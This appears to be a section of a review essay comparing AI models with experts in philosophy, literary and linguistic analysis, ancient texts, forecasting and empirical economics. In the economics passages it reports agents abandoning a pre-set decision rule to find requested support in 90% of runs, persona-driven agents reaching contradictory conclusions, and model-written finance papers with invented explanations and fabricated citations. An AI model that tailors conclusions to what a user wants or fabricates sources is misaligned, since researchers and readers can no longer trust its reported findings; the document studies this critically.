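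The last row may overstate the reward model's advantage, because the model had learned what people prefer and the tests also measure preference. The advantage remained when Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, at 77.0 against 62.8 for training on checked mathematics answers. But a judge's preference for a model's answer about travel plans or office emails is little evidence that the model can find the weak premise in an argument about free will.

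In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics problems, with code as an aid, showed the same trend in philosophy, physics, business and biology as in mathematics. The questions had reference answers, so the result is evidence of better answers to settled questions but doesn't show whether the model argues better about open ones.

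These models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and skill may carry over more in frontier models. One could test this directly by training a copy of a frontier model further on proofs and programs alone, then having philosophers compare its arguments with the original's without knowing which model wrote which. A cheaper test could use the conceptual arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected and measure whether the extra training brought the model's ratings of critiques closer to the experts'.

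## What models have done in philosophy and the humanities

Philosophers have scored models' answers to philosophical questions without knowing who wrote them. In one study from 2023 to 2025, they came to rate a model's answers above those of philosophy professors, but they also insisted more firmly over time that a model could not really do philosophy.

### Blind ratings by philosophers

For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 Chinese-speaking students and scholars of philosophy. Nine were students at the start and four were professors. Each year, each participant submitted at least two questions that they thought would best separate a person's answer from a model's. The participants also wrote a rubric for scoring six qualities from 1 to 5. An OpenAI model answered all the questions, while eleven professors from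 outside the group each answered one randomly chosen question. The participants then scored the anonymous answers.

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025 GPT-4.5 led on all six qualities, by the most on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and the least on originality (3.8 against 3.6). It scored 4.1 against 3.7 on philosophical depth. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so a repeat with one of them would probably show a larger lead.

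In the interviews, by contrast, most participants held by 2025 that the technology lacked the understanding and lived experience that philosophy grows out of. Most had resisted it in 2023, and one recalled dismissing ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 they found it useful for sorting definitions and literature. One participant had argued that a model's position on free will led to an absurd consequence, and complained that the model only repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory.

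Both results could be right, because the ratings covered single answers and this complaint is about how models respond to objections. A model might write a better answer than a professor and still be worse at defending it. The same participant said that models never challenge the framework of a question. Cooper and colleagues similarly worried that safety training might make models worse at challenging widely accepted ideas.

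The professors may not have set a very high standard. A specialist in aesthetics might have had to answer a question about logic, and participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, so they had little reason to spend long on an answer. The model also answered every question and each professor only one, so the two averages probably cover different questions. At most, the scores show that GPT-4.5 could beat what professors write on demand, which is much easier than beating their published work.

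The comparison also includes only eleven professors, and Meng and colleagues do not report how much the professors' scores varied. If the standard deviation was 0.6, the professors' average would have a standard error of 0.6/√11 ≈ 0.18. The model's overall lead of 0.44 would then be more than twice the standard error, but its lead of 0.2 on originality could easily be due to chance. The professors' average also rose by almost half a point in two years, although the same eleven people took part throughout. The questions may have become easier or the raters more generous, so the model's lead over the professors is more informative than the rise in its score.

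Raters may also have recognised the model's style. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice, and they did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Meng's participants had used models for years by 2025, and some could probably do at least as well. Given their opinion of AI, recognising the model's answers would more likely have lowered its scores than raised them.

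The preprint has other weaknesses. It describes the statistical analysis as ongoing. Its text implies that twelve participants remained in 2025, but its table lists fourteen. It also includes a chart of completion times for people, AI and the two together, but its description of the method mentions no such experiment.

A version with fewer authors appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop. The preprint had claimed that the model decisively surpassed the experts. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, in the passages Weinberg (2026) quotes, concludes more cautiously that participants credited AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. It says that participants failed to update their beliefs as the models improved, but also that the study led them to reconsider what is distinctively human about philosophy. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily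 Nous, suspects some stubborn shifting of standards as well.

Law professors showed a similar preference in a closer comparison. According to TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers*, Alejandro Salinas and colleagues had 16 US professors write and answer 40 questions typical of contracts courses. In 2,918 anonymous comparisons between a colleague's answer and a model's, the professors preferred the model's about 75% of the time. These were short answers for students, so the study measures teaching more than research.

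*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether models can recognise the philosophy of law behind a judge's opinion, such as how much weight the judge gives to a statute's wording, the statute's purpose or moral principle. Leading models agreed with law-trained readers about as closely as the readers agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the models match those readers, but the test could not have shown that they do better, because it used the readers' labels as the correct answers.

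Claims that models can match professional philosophers go back to much weaker systems. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes texts by GPT-3 as comparable to those of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. In the best-known experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writing and asked it ten questions that Dennett also answered. Experts on his work, shown his answer to each question alongside four from the model, identified his 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This was impressive imitation for its time, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 could argue as well as Dennett.

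### Articles and a competition

A journal article is a harder test than a short answer because it has to add something to an existing debate. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-written articles have appeared in peer-reviewed philosophy journals. One journal deliberately published a largely AI-authored article, according to an August 2026 guest post on Daily Nous. An editor who knows a model did most of the work may accept an article partly as an experiment, so its publication is weak evidence of how it would have fared among anonymous submissions. People may also have supplied the most important part, such as the choice of problem.

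The number of such articles is a poor measure of what models can do. Some journals have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions, many of them poor, while authors who get good work out of a model have reasons not to disclose it. Referees may also reject a paper solely because they suspect AI wrote it. One philosopher in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) objects that a worthwhile paper, like a proof, is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever wrote it.

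Eric Schwitzgebel defends giving human authors an advantage. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents his argument that the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that its view deserves attention, even if a model could have produced the same words. This is a reasonable way to choose what to read when time is short. It also means that a model's article would have to be better than a philosopher's to get the same attention.

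The first AI Philosophy Competition avoids this problem by admitting only essays that are mainly AI-generated. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The rules allow some human guidance, and each entrant has to explain in a report how the essays were produced. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Kenny Easwaran. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising the competition with funding from Forethought Research, and they expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

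The judges' verdicts should be the best evidence so far of how good AI-written philosophy can be, and the reports on method should help separate the models' contribution from the entrants'. But the competition includes no human essays, so a win will show only that an essay was better than other AI-generated ones. To compare the winner with professional work, somebody would have to send it to referees alongside ordinary submissions, without revealing who wrote any of them.

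### Systems built for philosophy

Some developers have built tools specifically for philosophical research, such as PhilLit, which finds and summarises philosophical writing. PhilLit attracted so many comments on Daily Nous in February 2026 that a reader had ChatGPT predict them and then explain the mistakes in its predictions (Daily Nous, *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*).

In March 2026, a Japanese team presented an automated system that writes commentaries on a given philosophy article. The team limited it to this task because philosophical literature is difficult for AI tools to use. Much of it is behind paywalls, articles follow no standard structure, and a good discussion often has to quote a text closely. The team used a language model to evaluate the commentaries, so the evaluation may have the same weaknesses as the writing.

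*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a more ambitious system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing and that exists as a working prototype. Pensatura divides a philosophical question into tasks for AI models, which look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer. It saves all of this work so that later inquiries can challenge or extend it. Each saved argument has premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and critics can challenge that claim as well as the premises.

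The consequence argument about free will shows why the separate support claim is useful. Its premises lead to the conclusion that our actions aren't up to us only if we add the claim that whatever follows from facts that aren't up to us isn't up to us either.

In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to a rule of this kind. Suppose nobody tosses a coin, although you could have. You had no way to make it land heads and no way to make it land tails, so it isn't up to you that it doesn't land heads, or that it doesn't land tails. These two facts imply that it lands on neither side, but you could have prevented that by tossing it. Someone who checked only the premises of the consequence argument would miss this objection. Defenders of the argument have since proposed other rules, and a record of this type could list each version with the objections to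 it.

Pensatura uses Lean to check arguments written in formal notation, but a support claim like this one would be an unchecked assumption in Lean. Clay and Ontiveros have also built in a way to assess probabilities, but there is no agreed method for assigning a probability to a disputed premise about free will.

The prototype uses about two billion tokens a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. At about three-quarters of a word per token, two billion tokens equal 15,000 books of 100,000 words each, though a system that keeps consulting its own record will process much of the same text more than once. For now, the prototype covers philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own tests.

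The claims about Pensatura's quality come from its makers. Clay finds it more impressive than he imagined in 2019, when he first had access to GPT-2, but he is asking philosophers to help define what would count as success. Weinberg, who introduced the post, considers the project an interesting experiment but doubts that the point of philosophy is to produce answers.

### Help with research and solved problems

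Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, gives one of the most favourable first-hand reports. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said ChatGPT Pro had enormously improved his formal work. It helped him with mathematics beyond his training for the "saturation view", a new theory in population ethics which holds that variety is valuable in itself and that each additional copy of the same type of life adds less value.

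In one simple formula with that feature, each copy adds half as much as the one before. If the first life is worth *w*, any number of copies together is worth less than

*w* + *w*/2 + *w*/4 + … = 2*w*.

On this theory, endless copies of one barely good life could never outweigh a large population of varied, excellent lives, which is one way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill's report is good evidence that models help with the verifiable part of such a theory, but weaker evidence that they can help establish whether variety has this kind of value.

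Other philosophers expect models to do more of the work themselves. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Oliver Laas discusses a recent book by Louis Vervoort. Vervoort argues that models can solve smaller philosophical problems, such as those about causation and free will. His method is to survey existing solutions and then look for a coherent theory that solves as many related problems as possible. He thinks models already do the survey very well and will take over more of the search for a theory. Laas replies that philosophers also invent problems and new ways of understanding the world, and he thinks it is an open question whether a model could found a new school of thought.

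Some enthusiasm about AI in philosophy has exceeded the evidence. In December 2024, a commenter on Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) shared a transcript of OpenAI's o1 struggling with variations on classic brainteasers. Those failures are weak evidence about current models, but the headline's claim was hard to defend at the time. Dan Kaufman, quoted in Leiter Reports (2026), complains that sympathetic colleagues either compare AI to a spell-checker or make grandiose claims, such as that it offers philosophers intellectual immortality.

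Strohmaier says there is no well-documented case of a model solving a philosophical problem, and the favourable reports don't contradict him. MacAskill describes help with his own theory, and Vervoort's claim about theory-building is partly a prediction. Strohmaier concedes that model-written papers are often painful to read, but he expects more spending on computing to bring better results. Pensatura is an early attempt at model-written philosophy. If it works, it should eventually produce the kind of case Strohmaier found missing, an argument that specialists accept and can trace to the system.

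### Literary and linguistic analysis

Literary scholars and linguists have tested current models in more detail. For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 open-ended questions from seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, who also wrote ideal answers to their own questions. Six of these experts scored 17 models' answers from 0 to 2 for completeness, accuracy and relevance. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (64.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59.9%).

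Many questions contain traps. One quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions about Desdemona. He has no suspicions at that point in the play, and "wretch" is a term of endearment, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption. Another presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asks for an analysis. The experts gave all 17 models zero on this question because none adequately explained how the new style changed the speech's meaning and made it a parody.

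Across all the models, the average score was 45.3% on logic questions and 35.1% on literary analysis. These averages understate what the best models can do, because they include small models and two that had only been pretrained. The best models also left out points that the experts wanted, but nobody gave the questions to other scholars for comparison. A Shakespeare specialist would probably spot the mistake about Othello, but might not make every point in a colleague's ideal answer. The scores therefore don't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better or worse than a typical literary scholar.

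The two models with only pretraining scored below 3%, while later versions from the same developers scored between 30% and 49%. Foster and colleagues conclude that further training adds linguistic skills one at a time without creating a general ability to analyse language. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that models with only pretraining continue a text and have not learned to answer questions. The uneven results among the fully trained models are better evidence for Foster and colleagues' conclusion.

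The study also shows how a weak grader can reward bad interpretation. In one question, Jane asks where Rob got a gardener's phone number, and Rob answers as if she meant his bright shirt, since "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model explained the joke by referring to a vinyl record that isn't in the story. Qwen3 14B, a small model, gave this explanation full marks, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it zero. A model trained on Qwen's scores could learn to invent double meanings.

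Models have done better at linguistic analysis where the answer follows from a definite pattern. In 2025 the linguists Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes published tests in which OpenAI's o1 did much better than other models. It correctly diagrammed both meanings of "Rowan fed his pet chicken", in which Rowan either feeds a chicken he keeps as a pet or gives chicken meat to his pet. It also worked out the rules governing sounds in 30 languages that the researchers had invented, so it can't have remembered the answers. This is close to what linguists do with a language that is new to them. However, the researchers compared the answers with correct analyses, not with other linguists' work on the same tasks, so the tests are stronger evidence of expert-level skill than of an advantage over experts.

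In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 models compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, with versions by GPT-4. Some comparisons were blind, and others labelled the passages as human or AI. Both people and models were biased towards work they believed to be human, so only the blind comparisons are much use for judging the quality of the writing.

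### Ancient texts

Work on damaged texts allows a much more direct comparison with experts, because researchers can hide surviving letters and test how well models and experts restore them. In 2022 Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues did this with Ithaca, a specialised model trained on Greek inscriptions. Historians working alone restored 25% of the hidden passages correctly, and Ithaca restored 62%. Historians who could see Ithaca's suggestions restored 72%, so their own knowledge still improved on the model's results.

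Ithaca clearly surpassed experts in accuracy at restoring missing text in ancient Greek inscriptions, but the task was narrow because the gaps were at most ten characters long. Its advantage came largely from having tens of thousands of inscriptions to draw on, which contain more parallels than anybody can remember.

Dates are harder to check because historians assigned most of the accepted dates, and a model that correctly dated an inscription they had misdated would get a worse score. Ithaca's estimates were about 30 years from the accepted date ranges on average, and those of Aeneas, a 2025 model for Latin inscriptions, were about 13 years away. For a disputed group of Athenian decrees, Ithaca's estimates averaged 421 BC, which supports the later of two dates that historians have proposed. A known official's name in an inscription or a newly found fragment can settle such a dispute.

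Physical evidence can provide an independent check on both models and experts. In 2025 Mladen Popović and colleagues published Enoch, a model that dates the Dead Sea Scrolls from their handwriting. They trained it on manuscripts with radiocarbon dates and applied it to 135 others. Experts on ancient handwriting considered 79% of its estimates realistic. The experts may be wrong about some of the rest, and radiocarbon tests on those scrolls could show which.

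Models have also helped recover texts that nobody could read. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of scrolls in Herculaneum, and they crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. Researchers scan the scrolls with X-rays, unwrap them digitally and use a model to detect traces of ink. In 2024 three students won a prize for revealing more than 2,000 characters of a Greek text about pleasure, probably by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Steinbauer (2026), in *News*, reports further progress in unwrapping the philosophical scrolls.

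The ink-detection model doesn't use Greek vocabulary or grammar, so it can't fill a gap with a plausible phrase, and scholars still have to read and interpret the letters. But it can give them new evidence. If an unread scroll contains a second copy of a damaged work, scholars will also be able to use that copy to determine which restorations proposed by philologists or models were right.

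## What models have done in the social sciences

Social scientists can check a forecast against what happens, but they cannot check an estimate of a policy's effect or the quality of a whole research paper that way. This makes it easier to tell whether models beat experts at prediction than at the later stages of research.

### Predicting experiments

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which researchers compared the answers of groups that had read different messages. They had GPT-4 simulate how people of various backgrounds would respond to each message. The correlation between its predictions and the 476 measured effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results the model can't have seen in training. Its forecasts were at least as accurate as those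 of members of the public.

Predictions can correlate highly with actual effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the actual effect. GPT-4 overestimated the effects, so its forecasts were better for choosing the most persuasive message than for estimating how many people it would persuade.

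In the same year, Steffen Lippert and colleagues compared GPT-4's forecasts with those of 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4's average forecasts and 0.87 for the experts' average. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts' pooled judgement, which is usually harder to match than a single expert's, but this was only one study.

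Models outperformed experts more clearly in neuroscience. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed 171 experts pairs of abstracts, one genuine and one with an altered result, and asked which was genuine. The experts were right 63% of the time and the models 81%. All of these models are now several generations old.

Some researchers want to use models in place of participants. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, tried this on a conjoint study, in which people choose between products that differ in several features. Adding a model's raw choices made the estimates of demand worse, but they improved when the team used a tenth of the real data to learn how the model's choices differed from people's.

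They also applied the method to a field experiment across many regions. Using real results from a tenth of the regions, it estimated an effect of −65 ± 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the others, and the full experiment gave −60 ± 8. If the regions are similar and independent, results from a tenth of them alone would have had an uncertainty of about 8 × √10 ≈ 25 basis points, so the model may have greatly reduced the data needed. But the estimate relied on some of the experiment's results, unlike a forecast made in advance, and it was not compared with expert forecasts.

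### Predicting events

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, tests models on events that have not happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. It uses the squared-error penalty described earlier, so lower scores are better. In the first comparison, superforecasters clearly beat the best models. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, which was better than the general public but worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Judging by the square roots of these scores, the gap is small, with the model's probabilities typically about 32 percentage points from the outcome and the superforecasters' about 28.

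The superforecasters were scored on their combined forecast, so a model could score worse than that and still beat most of them individually. Their forecasts dated from 2024, and the organisers had to adjust for differences in how hard the questions were. Developers have released much stronger models since.

In the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the summer of 2025. An AI system won the cup in 2026.

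Luck plays a large part in a forecasting contest with a few dozen questions. If 500 equally skilled forecasters enter, each has a 0.2% chance of winning, so an AI win would be hard to attribute to luck alone unless a large share of the entrants were AI systems. The winner may still be less accurate than a forecast that pools all the entrants' predictions.

Most entrants are not specialists in the subjects they forecast, but specialists did poorly in Tetlock's study and the best amateurs later did well. So a model that beats the best amateurs probably forecasts events over the next few months better than the typical political scientist does. There is no comparable record for forecasts of slow social change over decades.

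In finance, Huang and colleagues cite work by Sean Cao and others in which an AI system beat human analysts at some tasks in predicting share returns, mainly where knowledge of a company's particular circumstances mattered less. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, report gains over traditional machine learning, not over economists, at explaining price movements. Their system produces rules that people can read, which could help economists discover causes of price changes that existing theories leave out.

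### Estimating what a policy caused

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared AI agents with people who had done the same task, which was to estimate how eligibility for DACA affected full-time work. DACA is a US programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation and permission to work. An agent is a model that can write and run code, read the output and continue without help.

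RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes a study in which three AI agent systems and 146 human teams worked through three tasks. In the first, they designed their own study; the second prescribed a research design but left many choices open; and the third supplied a cleaned dataset and a tightly specified method. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, people and agents generally had similar median estimates, but more of the human estimates were extreme.

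If two groups' estimates have the same mean, the estimates from the group with the smaller spread are more accurate on average, whatever the true effect is. As with the averaged inflation forecasts earlier, a group's mean squared error is the squared error of its average plus the variance of its estimates. Suppose human and AI estimates both average 3 percentage points, with standard deviations of 4 and 2. If the true effect is 5, the expected squared error is 4 + 16 = 20 for a single human team and 4 + 4 = 8 for a single AI agent. The difference of 12 comes entirely from the variances, so it would be the same for any true effect. But the average of a great many teams would be as accurate as the average of a great many agents, so the agents would not have surpassed economists as a group. The example also assumes equal means, which similar medians don't guarantee, especially when some estimates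 are extreme.

Grundl then had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview review the submissions. Each model ranked the submissions in 300 groups, each containing one by a human team and three by agents. All three models produced the same average order, with the human teams last. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were reviewing submissions by agents built on those same models, but Gemini had no submission in the contest. No people took part in the ranking, so it shows which analyses models rank highly and is weaker evidence of which ones economists would prefer.

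RM Compare, which sells a comparative marking system, sees a risk in the narrower range of the AI estimates. If the prescribed method contains a mistake, agents that all follow it closely will agree on a wrong answer, whereas a few of the human teams, whose estimates vary more, might avoid it.

### Agents against the finance teams

Huang and colleagues found larger differences when they gave 158 runs of GPT-5.2 the same six questions about futures trading that 164 human teams had answered. The table shows the median estimate of the annual change, in percent. In brackets is the width of the range that contains the middle 80% of estimates.

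| What may have changed | GPT-5.2 | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 (7.5) | −1.1 (27.3) |
| Trading cost (realised spread) | −0.2 (25.7) | 0.0 (28.4) |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 (0.1) | −3.3 (3.7) |
| Clients' trading cost | −0.8 (16.2) | 0.1 (27.1) |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 (120.2) | 0.0 (2.5) |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 (11.5) | 0.0 (248.5) |

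The human and AI estimates followed different distributions on every question except the general trading cost, according to a statistical test. The middle 80% of the model's estimates covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of the human estimates on five questions, but the middle half was narrower on only three. People produced the most absurd figures, including one team's estimate that clients' trading costs changed by about minus six million percent a year.

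The model also made mistakes. About a tenth of its runs reported that the share of market orders grew by 120% a year or more. Such growth can't last, because a share that started at 10% would pass 100% within three years. An experienced economist should have noticed this before submitting the result.

The model's estimates were mostly closer together because it made similar choices across runs. It usually fitted a straight-line trend, rarely used daily data and hardly ever removed outliers or the first and last minutes of trading. Earlier OpenAI models did much the same. The agent may have made these choices partly because it never saw the trades, whereas a person who can see the data has more reason to worry about outliers. The data were confidential, so the agent received only a description, wrote code for a local computer to run and revised the code when it failed.

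Huang and colleagues compared the AI's estimates with those of the human teams, and neither people nor models judged the quality of the AI's work. They call a departure from the human estimates an "AI error" but take no position on whether it is wrong. Including only the eight human teams with the best credentials, code and peer reviews changed little. On the harder questions, the human and AI medians differ, so a smaller spread no longer shows which side is more accurate.

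### The same data and the opposite verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the data that Breznau's 73 teams had analysed. Each agent was run twenty times. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, estimated 1,058 statistical models, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, estimated 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of twenty human teams. In all three groups, most estimates could not be distinguished from zero, and the agents' results were broadly in line with the human teams' results.

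The agents also tried to reproduce 72 figures from an earlier article on the subject. With the original code, they reproduced all but one, which the article had printed with the wrong significance marker. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact numbers, although Claude Code got the direction and significance right in 69% of cases and Codex in 78%. The article had left out details that human economists would also have had to guess, such as how to treat people who did not report their income.

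The agents were much less reliable at turning estimates into a conclusion. A study might set a decision rule in advance, such as calling the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for supporting results, its estimates hardly changed, but it found support in 90% of runs, mostly by leaving out the decision rule.

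Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views did not shift their average estimates or their verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), however, reports that agents with assigned personas often reached conflicting conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. On immigration, they reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. The two studies used different instructions and agents, and users can apparently get either neutral or partisan results, so it would be premature to describe agents in general as one or the other.

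Human experts reviewed the agents' reports in the second study, and 78% of the reports satisfied a majority of the reviewers. This is one of the few results in this area based on human judgement, and it suggests that the agents write competent reports. It also shows that competent writing is weak evidence of accuracy, because reviewers struggled to find clear faults in reports that contradicted one another.

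One response is to run every reasonable analysis instead of trusting one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* used agents to map the range of plausible estimates for the immigration question, then checked where the human teams' results fell within it. About 13.5% of the teams' results were in the most extreme 5% of the range, so the teams reported extreme results more often than they would have if they had chosen analyses at random.

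*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies the idea to published papers. Its agents use a paper's data and code to reproduce the main result, then run a grid of defensible alternative analyses and report whether the conclusion holds. A person reviews one configuration file before the run begins. An economist could do any one of these analyses, but few journals could find people to do hundreds for every article. If the agents' checks are sound, models could soon produce more information about which published results are fragile than economists now have.

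### Papers written from start to finish

Project APE, short for Autonomous Policy Evaluation, has gone furthest in automating whole papers. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs it, and *Project APE* (2026) lists its stages. They are roughly these:

1. The system looks for a policy whose effects public data might reveal, such as a law that some states passed before others.
2. It chooses a research design.
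3. It downloads the data and writes the code to analyse them.
4. It drafts the paper, and models act as referees.
5. It checks that the code runs and that the output matches the paper.

About three-quarters of the papers use a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose employment rises from 60% to 63% in a state that passes a law, and from 58% to 59% in one that doesn't. The estimated effect is (63 − 60) − (59 − 58) = 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law, and much of the skill is in finding a comparison group that makes this assumption believable.

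The project ranks its papers in a tournament against recent articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers at a time and picks the better one. It is instructed to favor novel questions, credible designs and honesty about limitations. The ranking method, TrueSkill, gives each paper an estimated quality μ and an uncertainty σ, and orders papers by μ − 3σ. Usually μ starts at 25 and σ at 25/3, so a new paper scores 25 − 25 = 0. It rises only if it wins often enough to combine a high μ with a low σ. A paper with μ = 30 and σ = 2 scores 24, ahead of one with μ = 32 and σ = 4, which scores 20.

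Human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) scored ideas and execution separately for 912 AI papers and 41 human ones to find out why.

A model isolated each paper's idea by reducing the abstract and introduction to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, without results or details of the methods. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and scored their execution out of 5.

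| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an exceptional idea | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution overall | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why the effect occurs | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Quality of data | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. The AI papers did best on robustness checks, where the gap with human papers was small and could easily be due to chance. This fits other evidence that agents are good at trying many versions of an analysis. The gap in data quality may exist partly because APE uses only public data, while economists can negotiate access to confidential tax or health records.

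Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas. This figure is the gap in idea scores divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps, 2.23/(2.23 + 0.90), so it doesn't mean that better ideas would close 71% of the gap in the tournament. Execution scores predicted a paper's tournament rank better than idea scores did, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.22 respectively. Ideas may still be the main bottleneck, but this is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

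The idea scores have other problems. The models that gave them had learned mainly from management research, with journal prestige as the measure of quality. Prestigious journals had already accepted all 41 human papers, while the AI papers included almost everything the system had produced. A fairer comparison would use ordinary submissions by economists, most of which those journals reject. Models also did all the scoring, and a human economist might rank the papers differently.

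So the results suggest that by early 2026 the system's papers rarely matched those in the best journals, at least according to these judges. The results do not show that AI papers are worse than typical economics papers.

### Whether agents depend on a crowded literature

If models mostly recombine existing work, they should write better papers on subjects that many economists have already studied. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, tested this on APE's papers using about 1.67 million economics abstracts. A program turned each abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects had similar lists. For each APE paper *i*, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

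*Sᵢ* = (1/100) Σⱼ exp((*sᵢⱼ* − 1)/τ),

where *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between paper *i* and abstract *j*, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. With τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with 0.7 for only 0.05. A high score means that the paper has many close neighbours.

AI papers that scored one standard deviation higher on this score tended to have 45 more Elo points, another measure of tournament performance. Under the standard Elo formula, a 45-point lead gives a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The average human paper was 480 points ahead of the average AI paper, so a crowded literature explains little of that gap.

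Zampa found no clear relationship among the human papers and suggests that AI depends more on familiar subjects. The human estimate was 11 Elo points, but with only 41 papers its 95% confidence interval ran from −34 to 56, which includes the AI figure of 45. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on the TrueSkill score but not on Elo. A model judged the papers, and it may simply have rated papers on familiar subjects higher.

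The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. If the hypothesis is right, models will surpass economists first on well-studied policies such as the minimum wage.

### Finance papers with explanations added afterwards

In 2025, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov automatically generated hundreds of finance papers, showing that a paper can look competent without adding any knowledge. Software searched more than 30,000 possible signals in company accounts for ones that predicted share returns, and kept those that passed demanding tests. A language model then named each signal and wrote several complete papers about it, each with a different theory of why it predicted returns. Huang and colleagues describe the risk as "industrialized post-hoc storytelling" and note that some of the papers' citations were fabricated.

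Suppose a signal based on unsold inventory predicts low returns. One version of the paper might say that investors overlook the inventory, and another that firms with a lot of it are safer, so investors accept a lower return from them. Both explanations fit the result because the model wrote them to fit it. To find out which is right, somebody would have to find a prediction on which they differ and test it on new data. For example, the first explanation predicts that the firms' next accounts will surprise investors, while the second does not.

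The tests of the signals may still contain real information about share prices, but the explanations add nothing to that evidence, however professional they sound. Neither people nor models ranked the papers against human work, because the project was a demonstration. Human researchers also invent explanations after seeing their results, but a model can do it hundreds of times for very little money.

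### Finding errors in economic theory

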